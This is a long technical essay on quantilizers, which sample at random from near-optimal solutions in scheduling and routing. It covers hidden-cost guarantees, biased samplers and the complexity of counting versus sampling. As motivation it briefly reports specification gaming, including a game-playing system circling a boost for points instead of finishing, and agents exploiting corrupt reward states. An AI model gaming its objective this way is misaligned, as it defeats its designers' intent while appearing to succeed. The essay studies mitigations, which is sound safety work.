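# Sampling near-optimal solutions in combinatorial optimization: how hard it is, and what biased samplers do to a quantilizer's guarantee

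## What a quantilizer asks of a scheduling or routing solver

Combinatorial optimization is the search for the best member of a finite set that is usually far too large to list. For example, a dispatcher might choose the order of a van's deliveries, or a factory the order of jobs on a machine. Each complete answer is a solution. The feasible set contains the solutions that satisfy every stated constraint, such as no delivery after the shop closes or no job before its parts arrive. The objective is the modelled quantity that the planner wants to keep small, such as route length. The number of solutions grows so fast with the size of the problem that 20 jobs on one machine can run in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders.

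Take a case small enough to check by hand. Four jobs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours have to run on one machine without breaks, and the objective is total completion time, the sum of the times at which the four jobs finish. Write 2134 for the order that starts with the 2-hour job, goes on to the 1-hour job, and so on. There are 24 orders. The best runs the shortest jobs first, and only four others come within 10% of it:

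| Order | Jobs finish after (hours) | Total completion time |
|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 20 |
| 2134 | 2, 3, 6, 10 | 21 |
| 1324 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 21 |
| 1243 | 1, 3, 7, 10 | 21 |
| 2143 | 2, 3, 7, 10 | 22 |

The other 19 orders score between 23 and 30. A near-optimal set contains all feasible solutions whose objective value is within a stated margin of the optimum, so these five orders are the near-optimal set for a margin of 10%.

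An ordinary solver returns one solution and a bound on the best possible score. Most exact solvers split the feasible set into parts, compute an optimistic estimate of the best score in each part, and discard any part whose estimate is no better than the best solution found so far. A solver that stops early might have found 2134 and proved that no order scores below 20. It then reports a score of 21 and a gap to the bound of 1, or about 5%. With a little more time, it finds 1234 and closes the gap to zero. Either way, the user doesn't learn how many other orders score about as well, because the solver saves time by not examining them.

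### Why anyone would want a random good solution

Suppose the 2-hour job throws up dust that spoils the 3-hour job if the 3-hour job runs directly after it. This is a hidden cost, meaning harm from a solution that is never negative, that the objective does not measure, and that the solver has no information about. Six of the 24 orders run the 3-hour job directly after the 2-hour job. Only one of the five near-optimal orders does, 1234, but the solver returns that order every time. A uniform random draw from the near-optimal set would spoil the job one time in five.

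Dust is a tame and favourable example, but objectives do fail in this way when a system optimizes them hard enough. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases from machine learning. In one, a system that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners maximized its score by circling over a single boost instead of finishing the race.

Making the objective more accurate helps less than one might hope, at least in the worst case. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any amount of misspecification, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic proxy. The proof constructs a proxy that disagrees with the true values only in a tiny region around the worst outcome. According to the paper, this proxy is not a natural one, and many proxies are not catastrophic. The theorem therefore doesn't estimate how often scheduling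 objectives go wrong, but it does show that an objective can be right nearly everywhere and still be unsafe to maximize.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit the damage while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her motivating case, a system that must make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. Her quantilizer draws at random from the top few percent of actions instead of taking the best one.

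The definition needs a base distribution, which is a trusted distribution over feasible solutions, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. A q-quantilizer draws from the base distribution restricted to its top fraction q by objective. More exactly, let p(x) be the base probability of solution x, and let t be the smallest value such that the solutions scoring t or less have a combined base probability of at least q. Then the quantilizer

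- draws each solution that scores below t with probability p(x)/q,
- never draws a solution that scores above t,
- shares the remaining probability among the solutions that score exactly t, in proportion to p(x).

With a uniform base over the 24 orders and q = 5/24, the threshold t is 22 and each of the five near-optimal orders has probability 1/5. The average total completion time is then 21, against 25 for an order drawn from all 24. The rule for ties matters when the top fraction q includes only part of a group of tied orders. At q = 3/24, the order 1234 has probability 1/3, and the three orders that score 21 share the other 2/3, so each has 2/9. Carey instead permits an arbitrary ranking of tied solutions, which here would give two of the three a probability of 1/3 and the last one 0. At q = 1 the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards 0 it becomes an ordinary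 optimizer.

A value in the middle of that range can do better than either end. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. Two ordinary outputs each have a base probability of 0.49, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a base probability of 0.02 and an acceptability of 0.4. The flawed reward scores them at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare bad output ranks first and a maximizer always picks it. A draw from the base has an average acceptability of 0.743. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 would pick the bad output 4% of the time and the best one 96% of the time, for an average of 0.88. At q = 0.02 it would always pick the bad output, just as the maximizer does.

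How small q can safely be depends on where the objective goes wrong, which the user doesn't know. In a five-output calculation, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) tracks the true reward as optimization of a proxy grows stronger. With one proxy, the true reward climbs from 0.3085 to about 0.666 and then falls to 0.398, so stopping early helps. With another, the true reward falls with every step away from the base, so a quantilizer with q below 1 would still do harm, though less than a maximizer.

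The quantilizer's worse score comes with a limit on its expected hidden cost, which is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds for any hidden cost that is never negative. Carey proves that if the omitted part of the objective could be a benefit or a harm of any size, no strategy except sampling from the base distribution itself keeps any guarantee.

The planner therefore needs good reason to trust the base distribution. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, and warns that the method depends strongly on this choice. A uniform distribution over feasible schedules is convenient, and most samplers target it, but it doesn't reflect what people do, and a planner who has never seen most of those schedules has little reason to think them harmless on average. A record of the orders that experienced dispatchers chose would be a better base.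 If those dispatchers chose from the five near-optimal orders half the time, that set would correspond to q = 1/2 instead of 5/24.

### Optimization pressure

Optimization pressure measures how strongly a choice is selected from the base distribution, in bits, as log2(1/q). One bit restricts the choice to the better half of the base distribution, and two bits restrict it to the best quarter. The quantilizer with q = 5/24 applies log2(4.8), or about 2.26 bits. A solver that always returns 1234 applies log2(24), or about 4.58 bits, the maximum for a uniform base over 24 orders.

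The unit goes back to Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which defines the power behind an outcome as the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good. This definition applies to a single outcome, so if the quantilizer draws 1234, that draw gets 4.58 bits, even though the rule that produced it, measured by log2(1/q), applied only 2.26. The rule's figure is the relevant one for limiting harm, because if 1234 alone had a hidden harm, the quantilizer would cause it in one draw out of five.

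Pressure is also different from effort. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that his measure leaves out the number of trials a search needed. For a quantilizer, this separation is useful, or at least unavoidable, because drawing fairly from a near-optimal set can take far more computation than finding the optimum while applying less pressure.

This trade could matter in guaranteed-safe AI, a family of designs in which a verifier checks a system against a formal safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the family. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis of a British research programme on such designs, lists last-mile delivery routing and supply chain management among the possible applications. A specification can pass every check and still omit a harm, and *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*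 (Kolly and Segerie) calls relying on a partial specification for decades potentially risky. Choosing at random among the verified plans limits how much an optimizer can exploit whatever the specification leaves out.

### Finding, counting and drawing

A planner who wants to quantilize must do three tasks, and being able to do one doesn't mean being able to do the others. Their difficulty can differ enormously, even for the same feasible set.

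Finding means producing one near-optimal order. Minimizing total completion time on one machine requires no search, because sorting the jobs from shortest to longest gives an optimal order. Most scheduling and routing problems are much harder, but solvers are built for this task and often do it well.

Counting means establishing that there are five such orders. The sorted order 1234 doesn't reveal that number, but the planner needs it to relate the margin to q. Someone who fixes a margin of 10% can't tell how much optimization pressure the draw applies without knowing, or at least estimating, the size of the near-optimal set. If they fix q instead, they have to find the threshold t.

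Drawing means giving each of the five orders a probability of 1/5. The obvious method is to shuffle the jobs, compute the score, and try again until it is 22 or less. This makes each qualifying order equally likely, and with four jobs it takes 4.8 attempts on average. Adding jobs quickly makes it slower. With a fifth job of 5 hours, 14 of the 120 orders lie within 10% of the optimum, and with a sixth of 6 hours, 49 of the 720 do. The share of qualifying orders has fallen from 21% to 12% to 7%, while their number has grown from 5 to 49. Large instances thus tend to have too many near-optimal solutions to list, but too small a share of them to find by random shuffling.

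Running an ordinary solver many times with different random seeds is no substitute. It yields a variety of good solutions, but their probabilities depend on the path of the search rather than on a distribution someone chose. A procedure that returned 1234 in nine runs out of ten and each of the other four orders in one run out of forty would always give a near-optimal order. But it would expose the planner to the dust 90% of the time instead of 20%.

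LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter called training one an open problem. Scheduling is easier in one respect, because the constraints and objective are explicit, so no system has to learn the intended distribution and the whole difficulty lies in sampling.

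The existing experiments were run in the less favorable kind of setting. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations in three simulated control tasks and games. On all three, these approximate quantilizers beat systems trained to maximize the flawed reward. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, they did clearly better in one task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that his systems had only samples from the base distribution and only approximated the quantilizer's own distribution. Either error might explain the weaker results, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

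### Uniform over what?

A solver works on encodings of schedules, and one schedule can have several encodings, so a sampler that is perfectly uniform over encodings may not be uniform over schedules. The sampler is uniform over both if every solution has the same number of encodings. For example, every round trip through five addresses can be written as ten different lists, because the list can start at any address and run in either direction. A uniform draw over lists is therefore also a uniform draw over trips.

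This evenness disappears when the machines are identical. If the four jobs are split among four identical machines, each of which runs its shortest job first, a schedule is a grouping of the jobs, and there are 15 groupings. A typical model labels the machines A to D and records one letter per job, which makes 4^4 = 256 encodings. The schedule that puts every job on its own machine has 24 encodings, one for each way of assigning the letters. The schedule that puts all the jobs on a single machine has 4, so a uniform draw over encodings picks the first schedule six times as often as the second.

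The distortion remains when we sample only from good solutions. The best total completion time is now 10 hours, and nine schedules are within 30% of it, at 13 hours or less. Seven of these have 24 encodings each, and the other two, which leave two machines idle, have 12 each. A uniform draw over near-optimal encodings therefore picks each of the seven with probability 1/8 and each of the two with probability 1/16, while a uniform draw over schedules would pick each of the nine with probability 1/9. If running an extra machine does some hidden harm, sampling encodings makes that harm more likely than sampling schedules would.

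Such a sampler is still an exact quantilizer, but its base distribution favours schedules with many encodings, and an assurance about the uniform distribution over schedules does not cover it. The usual fix is to add a constraint that leaves one encoding per schedule. Here, requiring the first job to go on machine A and each later job to go on either a machine already in use or the next unused machine in alphabetical order cuts the 256 encodings to 15. Where no such constraint is available, the sampler can count the encodings of each schedule it draws and accept the draw with a probability inversely proportional to that number.

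## The cost guarantee and the sampling errors it tolerates

Taylor's limit on expected hidden cost is equivalent to a cap on the probability of each solution. The cap is more useful for judging a sampler, because a planner can apply it without knowing anything about the hidden cost.

### From average harm to single probabilities

Write p(x) for the base probability of solution x, s(x) for its probability under some other chooser, and c(x) for its hidden cost. Taylor's requirement is that, for every non-negative c,

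sum of s(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) × sum of p(x)c(x).

A chooser meets this requirement exactly when s(x) ≤ p(x)/q for every solution x.

Multiplying both sides of the cap, s(x) ≤ p(x)/q, by c(x) preserves the inequality because c(x) is never negative. Summing over all solutions then gives the requirement. Conversely, suppose a chooser breaks the cap at one solution y, so that s(y) > p(y)/q. If the hidden cost is 1 at y and 0 everywhere else, the chooser's expected hidden cost is s(y) and the base distribution's is p(y). The chooser's expected cost is then more than 1/q times the base distribution's, so the requirement fails. The planner can't rule this case out because they know nothing about c.

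A solution with p(y) = 0 is worse still. The base distribution never picks y, so any chooser that sometimes does can do unlimited harm even when the base does none. Carey proves this case separately and points out that it applies to some methods that look cautious. If a system adds a bonus for resembling human behaviour to its score and then takes the single best action, it puts all its probability on one action, which has base probability zero in a continuous space. A planner who uses the dispatchers' past orders as a base has the same problem with any order that no dispatcher ever chose.

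For the four jobs, with a uniform base and q = 5/24, the cap is 4.8 × 1/24 = 1/5. If only 1234 is harmful, the base distribution does harm in one draw out of 24 and the quantilizer in one out of five. This is exactly 4.8 times the base rate, so no proof could lower the limit. In the dust example, the base distribution spoils the job a quarter of the time, and 4.8 times that is 1.2, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit the probability. The quantilizer's actual rate happened to be 1/5, but the guarantee didn't ensure that. In general, the guarantee limits the probability of a yes-or-no harm only if the harm's base probability is below q.

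### Why no other chooser does better under the cap

A planner who accepts the cap gets the best average objective by giving the best solution as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This happens once the chosen solutions have a combined base probability of q, so the result is the q-quantilizer. Any chooser with a worse average puts some probability on one solution while a better one is still below its cap, and moving probability to the better one improves the average.

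Ties at the threshold don't affect this. The proportional rule, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives in closed form, and Carey's arbitrary ranking both stay within the cap and give the same average.

The guarantee also helps to choose q, provided the planner can put a rough number on how much hidden cost the base distribution incurs. Call this average k and express it in hours, so that it can be added to the total completion time. The sum of objective and hidden cost is then, on average, at most

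- 25 + k for a draw from all 24 orders,
- 21 + 4.8k for the quantilizer with q = 5/24,
- 20 + 24k for a solver that always returns 1234.

At k = 0.3 hours these come to 25.3, 22.44 and 27.2. Of all the values of q, 5/24 gives the lowest guaranteed sum whenever k is between 12.5 and 25 minutes. A smaller k favours a smaller q, so it makes sense for a planner who thinks ordinary schedules are nearly harmless to optimize harder, but this depends on how accurate their estimate of k is.

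The derivation fails if the objective can also omit benefits. Carey repairs it for benefits of at most b per solution by adding (1/q − 1) × b, or 3.8b here, to the worst-case bound. The extra term is needed because large hidden benefits in the base distribution can offset hidden harms that are equally large on average, and a quantilizer may keep the harms without the benefits. MIRI lists a related weakness among Taylor's own caveats, which is that ordinary actions in some situations tend to be very good or very bad. It also lists repeated games, where the factors for single decisions can multiply.

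### Counting bad options instead of averaging harm

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how a limit on the number of bad options can protect an agent. The agent moves among N states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In a corrupt state, the observed reward can differ from the true one by any amount. The agent explores all the states, picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least θ, goes there and stays. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the intuition with apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is probably fine.

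The proof needs three assumptions:

- At most b states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay wherever it likes.
- Good states are plentiful. For any level v, at most a fraction v of the states have a true reward below v, so at least half of them are worth 1/2 or more.

If n states are at or above the threshold θ, then in the worst case b of them are corrupt and give no true reward, and the rest give exactly θ. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least θ(1 − b/n). By the third assumption, n is at least (1 − θ)N, so the threshold 1 − √(b/N) gives the best guarantee, an average of at least (1 − √(b/N))². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this threshold is about 0.97 and the agent falls short of a perfect reward by at most about 0.06 per step.

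With a uniform base, this agent is a quantilizer with q = n/N. Its chance of landing on a corrupt state is at most b/n, which is Taylor's limit applied to a harm that either happens or doesn't. The planner needs different knowledge, though. They fix a score threshold instead of q, and must know that corrupt solutions are few compared with the near-optimal set. If at most one of the five near-optimal orders is bad, the risk is at most 1/5.

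I expect the limit on b to be the weak point in routing, where solutions share parts. If the map wrongly shows a closed bridge as open, most of the short routes may cross it, in which case a random draw will probably pick one of them. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem for plans that all collect their reward from one corrupt state. They propose sampling among plans that collect their rewards from separate sets of states, but consider the general version impractical because it needs too much data, memory and computation.

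They also tested the simpler agent in a small grid world with 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Depending on the test, one, two or four goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. Q-learning, a standard method that maximizes observed reward, got stuck on the corrupt tile and earned an average true reward of 0.03 or less. With four goal tiles, the randomizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, close to the 0.72 expected from choosing uniformly among the goal tiles and the corrupt one.

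With a single goal tile, thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all admit the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one. A uniform draw between them would earn about 0.45 at every threshold, but the agents earned 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 respectively. These differences are too large to be chance over 100 runs, so the agents probably weren't drawing uniformly. At the highest threshold, almost all of the protection was gone.

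### Samplers that favour some solutions

The cap helps bound how much a biased sampler can weaken Taylor's guarantee. Let Q(x) be the quantilizer's probability for solution x, and let the sampler's maximum density ratio, M, be the smallest number for which the sampler's probability for every x is at most M × Q(x). Since Q(x) is at most p(x)/q, the sampler's probability for x is at most (M/q) × p(x), so its expected hidden cost is at most M/q times that of the base distribution.

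A solver that always returns 1234 gives that order a probability of 1 instead of 1/5, so M = 5 and the factor is 5 × 4.8 = 24, the same as for a pure optimizer over 24 orders. A solver that returns 1234 in nine runs out of ten has M = 4.5 and a factor of 21.6, so the variety in its output lowers the factor only slightly. The bias adds log2(M) bits of optimization pressure. An almost-uniform sampler with ε = 0.1 has M of at most 1.1 and a factor of at most 5.28.

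The guarantee weakens only to the extent that the sampler overweights some solutions, so missing a solution does harm only by moving its probability to others. A sampler that can never find 2143 but draws the other four orders equally often has M = 1.25, because the probability of each of the four rises from 1/5 to 1/4.

M can also overstate the risk. Suppose a sampler draws from the five near-optimal orders 90% of the time and from all 24 orders the rest of the time. M is infinite because the sampler sometimes returns orders that the quantilizer never returns. But the sampler makes no order more than 0.9 × 4.8 + 0.1 = 4.42 times as likely as the base distribution does, which is below the factor of 4.8 that the planner had accepted. A sampler that sometimes returns worse solutions should therefore be compared directly with the base distribution.

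For the threshold agent, a maximum density ratio of M raises the risk of a corrupt choice from b/n to at most Mb/n. With one bad order among five and M = 5, this bound is 1, so it no longer guarantees any protection.

### Small total variation distance can hide a disaster

Many results on sampling, particularly for samplers that take random steps through the feasible set, limit the total variation distance δ instead of M. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampler and the intended distribution give to the same event. It also equals the total probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If no solution has a hidden cost above H, moving that much probability adds at most δH, so the expected hidden cost is at most

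(1/q) × (expected hidden cost of the base distribution) + δH.

The extra term doesn't shrink when the harm is rare in the base distribution. Suppose a near-optimal set contains a million schedules, one of which, z, is ruinous. With probability 0.99 the sampler draws uniformly from the set, and with probability 0.01 it returns z. Its total variation distance from uniform is just under 0.01, which most users would call excellent. But it raises the probability of z from one in a million to about one in a hundred, so M is about 10,001. If H has no known upper limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

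Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio under the sampler, is also a poor warning sign. For this sampler it is about 0.12 bits, while log2(M) is 13.3 bits. The average is small because the sampler rarely returns z.

This error affects the threshold agent less because its rewards lie between 0 and 1. H is therefore at most 1, and a total variation distance of 0.01 lowers the agent's average true reward by at most 0.01. That is acceptable if a corrupt choice means a lost hour in one schedule out of a hundred, but not if it means a fatal accident. A model that caps all harms at 1 doesn't distinguish between these cases.

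A planner can combine the two kinds of limit. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) study language models that choose among candidate answers using a learned, imperfect reward. One of their lemmas splits a chooser's probabilities at a cap of F times the base probabilities. Applied to hidden costs of at most H, the same step limits the expected hidden cost to F times its value under the base distribution, plus H times the excess (the total probability above the cap). For the sampler that favours z, a cap of F = 1/q leaves an excess of just under 0.01, and F = 10,001/q leaves none. The planner can use whichever cap gives the lower total.

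This doesn't help when harm has no upper limit. Sriraman and Block similarly prove that when rewards are unbounded, the loss in expected true reward can be arbitrarily large even if the learned reward almost always gives the better of two answers the higher score.

### Drawing from the base and rejecting

If the planner can sample from the base distribution, the simplest quantilizer is the same shuffle-and-retry loop, which returns the first draw in the top fraction q. Each attempt draws and keeps a given solution x above the threshold with probability p(x), and keeps some solution with probability q, so the loop returns x with probability p(x)/q. If a draw ties at the threshold, a further random choice decides whether to keep it. For q = 3/24, the loop always keeps 1234 when it is drawn, and keeps a drawn order that scores 21 with probability 2/3.

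The loop takes 1/q draws on average, or 1,000 for q = 0.001, so it becomes impractical when q shrinks exponentially with the number of jobs. It also needs the threshold, which the planner can estimate by first scoring a large batch of base draws.

A planner might stop after a fixed number of attempts and accept the last draw, even if it is not near-optimal. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the exact probabilities for choosing among a fixed number of draws with a yes-or-no test, which has the same output distribution as this procedure. With five attempts, each near-optimal order gets 3.31 times its base probability and every other order gets 0.39 times. No order exceeds the original factor of 4.8, so the cost guarantee still holds. Stopping early worsens the objective, because the draw misses the near-optimal set 31% of the time with five attempts and 0.9% of the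 time with 20.

But the fallback has to be a draw from the base distribution. If the planner instead returns the solver's answer, 1234, after five failures, that order has a total probability of 0.45, which is 10.8 times its base probability.

### The best of n draws

Another option is best-of-n sampling, which draws n solutions from the base distribution and returns the best one. It needs no threshold. It can return a solution x only if at least one of the n draws is x. Each draw is x with probability p(x), so by the union bound (the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances), the output is x with probability at most n × p(x). The expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution, the same guarantee as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

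The best of five draws from the 24 orders is 1234 with probability 0.19, which is 4.6 times its base probability and a little under the limit of 5. The average total completion time is 21.69 hours. A quantilizer with q = 1/5 has the same limit of 5 and averages 20.96 hours. Taking the best of five is convenient because it needs no threshold, but its average is about three quarters of an hour longer.

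The KL divergence again makes the sampler look closer to the base than the cap does. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reviews results that bound the divergence of the best of n draws from the base at ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which for n = 5 is 0.81 nats, or 1.17 bits. The cap allows log2(5), or 2.32 bits, which is the figure to use for an unknown hidden cost.

The union bound holds for any selection rule, and the draws don't have to be independent. A person, a second program or even an opponent who wants the worst outcome can pick from the n candidates, and the factor is still n, as long as each candidate on its own follows the base distribution. If the candidates come from a sampler whose probabilities are up to M times the base probabilities, the factor becomes n × M.

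## How hard it is to find, count and sample near-optimal solutions

A sampler with a small maximum density ratio M keeps most of a quantilizer's guarantee, but there may be no efficient way to build one. Counting a near-optimal set exactly is often #P-hard, but sampling from it requires at most random numbers and a subroutine that answers yes-or-no questions about solutions, and for some problems sampling is easy. The common claim that no efficient sampler exists because sampling near-optimal solutions is #P-hard confuses sampling with exact counting.

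### Counting can be hard where finding is easy

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions about whether a solution exists, where a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. An example is whether some order of the jobs has a total completion time of at most 22. #P is the class of corresponding counting problems, such as how many such orders there are. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and #P-hard if it would give one for every problem in #P. A #P-hard problem that is also in #P is #P-complete.

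Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a count of zero means that none does. Leslie Valiant, who introduced #P in 1979, showed that counting can be much harder. Suppose a depot has as many drivers as vans, and each driver is licensed for some of the vans. Fast algorithms can assign each driver a different van they are licensed to drive, whenever such an assignment exists. But the number of these assignments equals the permanent of a table with a 1 for each licensed pair and a 0 elsewhere, and Valiant proved that computing the permanent is #P-complete.

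### From counts to samples

In *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) showed that for self-reducible problems, approximate counting has a polynomial-time algorithm if and only if almost-uniform sampling does. A problem is self-reducible if fixing one part of the solution leaves a smaller instance of the same problem.

Near-optimal job orders have this property. If the 1-hour job goes first, it adds an hour to each of the four finishing times, so the finishing times of the other three jobs, measured from the end of the first, can total at most 18. If the 2-hour job goes first, they can total at most 14. The limit of 18 is 12.5% above the best total for the remaining three jobs, not 10%, so the counter must accept any limit on the objective, not just a fixed percentage above the optimum.

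Suppose an exact counter finds that three near-optimal orders start with the 1-hour job, two start with the 2-hour job, and none start with the others. The sampler therefore puts the 1-hour job first with probability 3/5. Two of those three orders continue with the 2-hour job, so it comes next with probability 2/3. A coin toss then settles the last two places. The order 1234 comes out with probability 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5, and the same calculation gives 1/5 for each of the other four. The sampler needs at most one count for each job available at each position, or 210 counts for 20 jobs, and never lists the near-optimal orders.

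Approximate counts distort these probabilities. If the counter returns 3.3 instead of 3 and 1.8 instead of 2, but is exact afterwards, the three orders that start with the 1-hour job have probability 0.216 each and the other two have 0.176. Vigoda (2006), in *Relationship between Counting and Sampling*, corrects this by rejecting some of the draws. The sampler can compute the probability of the order it has just built by multiplying the fractions it used. It keeps a favoured order only 9 times out of 11, starting again otherwise, and always keeps the other orders. Every order then has a probability of 0.176 per attempt, so the accepted draws are exactly uniform, and 88% of attempts succeed. In a large set the sampler can't look up the smallest probability, so Vigoda uses an approximate count of the whole set to choose the acceptance rate.

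A counter that uses random numbers may miss its error limits, so the sampler's output is only within some total variation distance δ of uniform. Even a small δ can allow a disaster, as the example of the million schedules showed, but here the planner can make δ tiny because the running time grows only with log(1/δ). In a set of N solutions, a distance of δ can raise a solution's probability from 1/N to at most 1/N + δ, so M is at most 1 + δN. With 20 jobs, N is at most 2.4 × 10^18, and δ = 4 × 10^-20 keeps M below 1.1. For that δ, log(1/δ) is only about ten times as large as for δ = 0.01.

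### From samples to counts

The reduction also works in reverse, so uniform draws from the near-optimal set can be used to estimate its size. About 3/5 of the draws start with the 1-hour job. With that job fixed in first place, about 2/3 of new draws put the 2-hour job second. With both jobs fixed, about half of new draws put the 3-hour job third. This leaves a single order, so the set contains about 1/(3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2) = 5 orders.

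Jerrum's textbook chapter *Sampling and counting* calculates how many samples are needed to estimate the number of matchings, which are sets of links in a network that share no endpoint. The proof removes the links one at a time. At least half of the matchings remain after each removal, so the fraction that remains is always large enough to estimate easily. For a network with m links, 75m²/ε² samples are enough to get within a relative error of about ε with probability 3/4. With 20 links and an error of 10%, that is 3 million samples.

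Samples don't give exact counts because of the factor 1/ε². Distinguishing a billion matchings from a billion and one requires a relative error of about 10^-9. A network needs at least 30 links to have that many matchings, and for 30 links the formula gives about 7 × 10^22 samples. Vigoda accordingly lists exact counting as sufficient for exact sampling, but not the reverse.

### Exactly uniform sampling with an NP oracle

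An NP oracle is an idealized subroutine that answers any question in NP in one step. In practice, people use SAT solvers in its place, which are programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed that random numbers and an NP oracle are enough for almost-uniform sampling, but they needed a stronger oracle for exact uniformity. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998) showed in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* that random numbers and an NP oracle are enough for exact uniformity too.

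Their theorem applies to any set whose members a computer can check quickly. This includes near-optimal sets, because checking a schedule only requires testing the constraints and computing the score. If the planner states the margin relative to an unknown optimum, the oracle can first find the optimum by repeatedly halving the range of possible scores.

Let n be the length of a solution in bits. If there are at most 2n² solutions, the algorithm uses the oracle to list them and picks one. Otherwise it uses a random function to divide the solutions into cells, and uses the oracle to check that every cell holds fewer than 2n² solutions. It picks a cell at random and lists the solutions in it. Then it draws a number between 1 and 2n² and returns the solution at that place in the list, or reports failure if the list is too short.

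Accepting some failures makes the result exactly uniform. Suppose the five near-optimal orders fall into two cells, three in one and two in the other, and the sampler picks a cell at random and draws a number from 1 to 4. Each order then has a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and three attempts in eight fail. Picking directly from the chosen cell's list would never fail, but it would give each order in the smaller cell a probability of 1/4 and each order in the larger cell 1/6. In general, Bellare and colleagues bound the failure rate by 80%, so 20 attempts all fail at most about 1% of the time.

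The theorem settles how hard sampling is in principle but doesn't provide a usable program. In *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013) found no published implementation and adapted the random cells into a practical sampler by giving up exact uniformity.

### Why the #P-hard label belongs to counting

The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to questions with alternating choices. NP includes the question of whether some schedule finishes by noon. The next level includes the question of whether some schedule finishes by noon under every one of exponentially many combinations of machine breakdowns, and each further level adds another alternation. Most complexity theorists believe that each level contains problems that the lower levels don't, but nobody has proved it. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a fast algorithm with access to exact counts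 of solutions could answer every question in the hierarchy.

Uniform sampling is not #P-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. If it were #P-hard, a fast algorithm could count exactly by using a uniform sampler as a subroutine. The procedure of Bellare and colleagues could serve as that sampler, so a fast algorithm could count exactly with only random numbers and an NP oracle. By Toda's theorem, it could then answer every question in the hierarchy. But fast algorithms with random numbers and an NP oracle can answer only questions within the third level, so all the higher levels would collapse into it.

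Sampling near-optimal solutions is at least as hard as finding one, because a sampler's output is a solution. So if finding one is NP-hard, sampling is too. An NP oracle makes both possible in polynomial time.

### What is known for particular problems

Many published results concern all feasible solutions, and adding a limit on the objective can completely change how hard the problem is. In this table, "fast" means polynomial time, and "sampling" means uniform or almost-uniform sampling.

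| Problem | Solutions covered | Exact counting | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job orders under precedence constraints | All feasible | #P-complete | Fast |
| Knapsack loads | All feasible | #P-complete | Fast |
| Knapsack loads within 10% of the best value | Near-optimal | #P-hard | NP-hard |
| Assignments | All feasible | #P-complete | Fast |
| Paths up to a given length in an acyclic network | Near-optimal | #P-complete | Fast |
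| Integer programs with a fixed number of variables | Both | Fast | Fast |
| Tours when every pair of stops has a link | All feasible | Fast | Fast |
| Tours up to a given length, arbitrary distances | Near-optimal | #P-hard | NP-hard |

**Job orders.** A precedence constraint requires one job to come before another, and a linear extension is an order that respects all such constraints. Finding one is easy, because a planner can keep adding any job whose predecessors are already in place. Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that counting them all is #P-complete. *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets* (Dittmer and Pak, 2018) showed that this holds even if no chain of constraints contains more than two jobs. The best exact algorithms take exponential time. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than $2^n$* (Oka, 2026) reduced the growth rate for n jobs from 2^n to about 1.791^n. For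 40 jobs, that means roughly 13 billion steps instead of 1.1 trillion, before smaller factors.

Sampling these orders is still fast. The survey *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023) cites an algorithm by Mark Huber that draws them exactly uniformly, and *An optimal (ε,δ)-approximation scheme for the mean of random variables* (2017) gives a running time of order n³ ln n for uniform sampling. So sampling can be easy even when counting is hard. But these algorithms draw from all valid orders, regardless of quality. Under general precedence constraints, even minimizing total completion time on one machine is NP-hard, so drawing from the optimal orders alone is NP-hard too.

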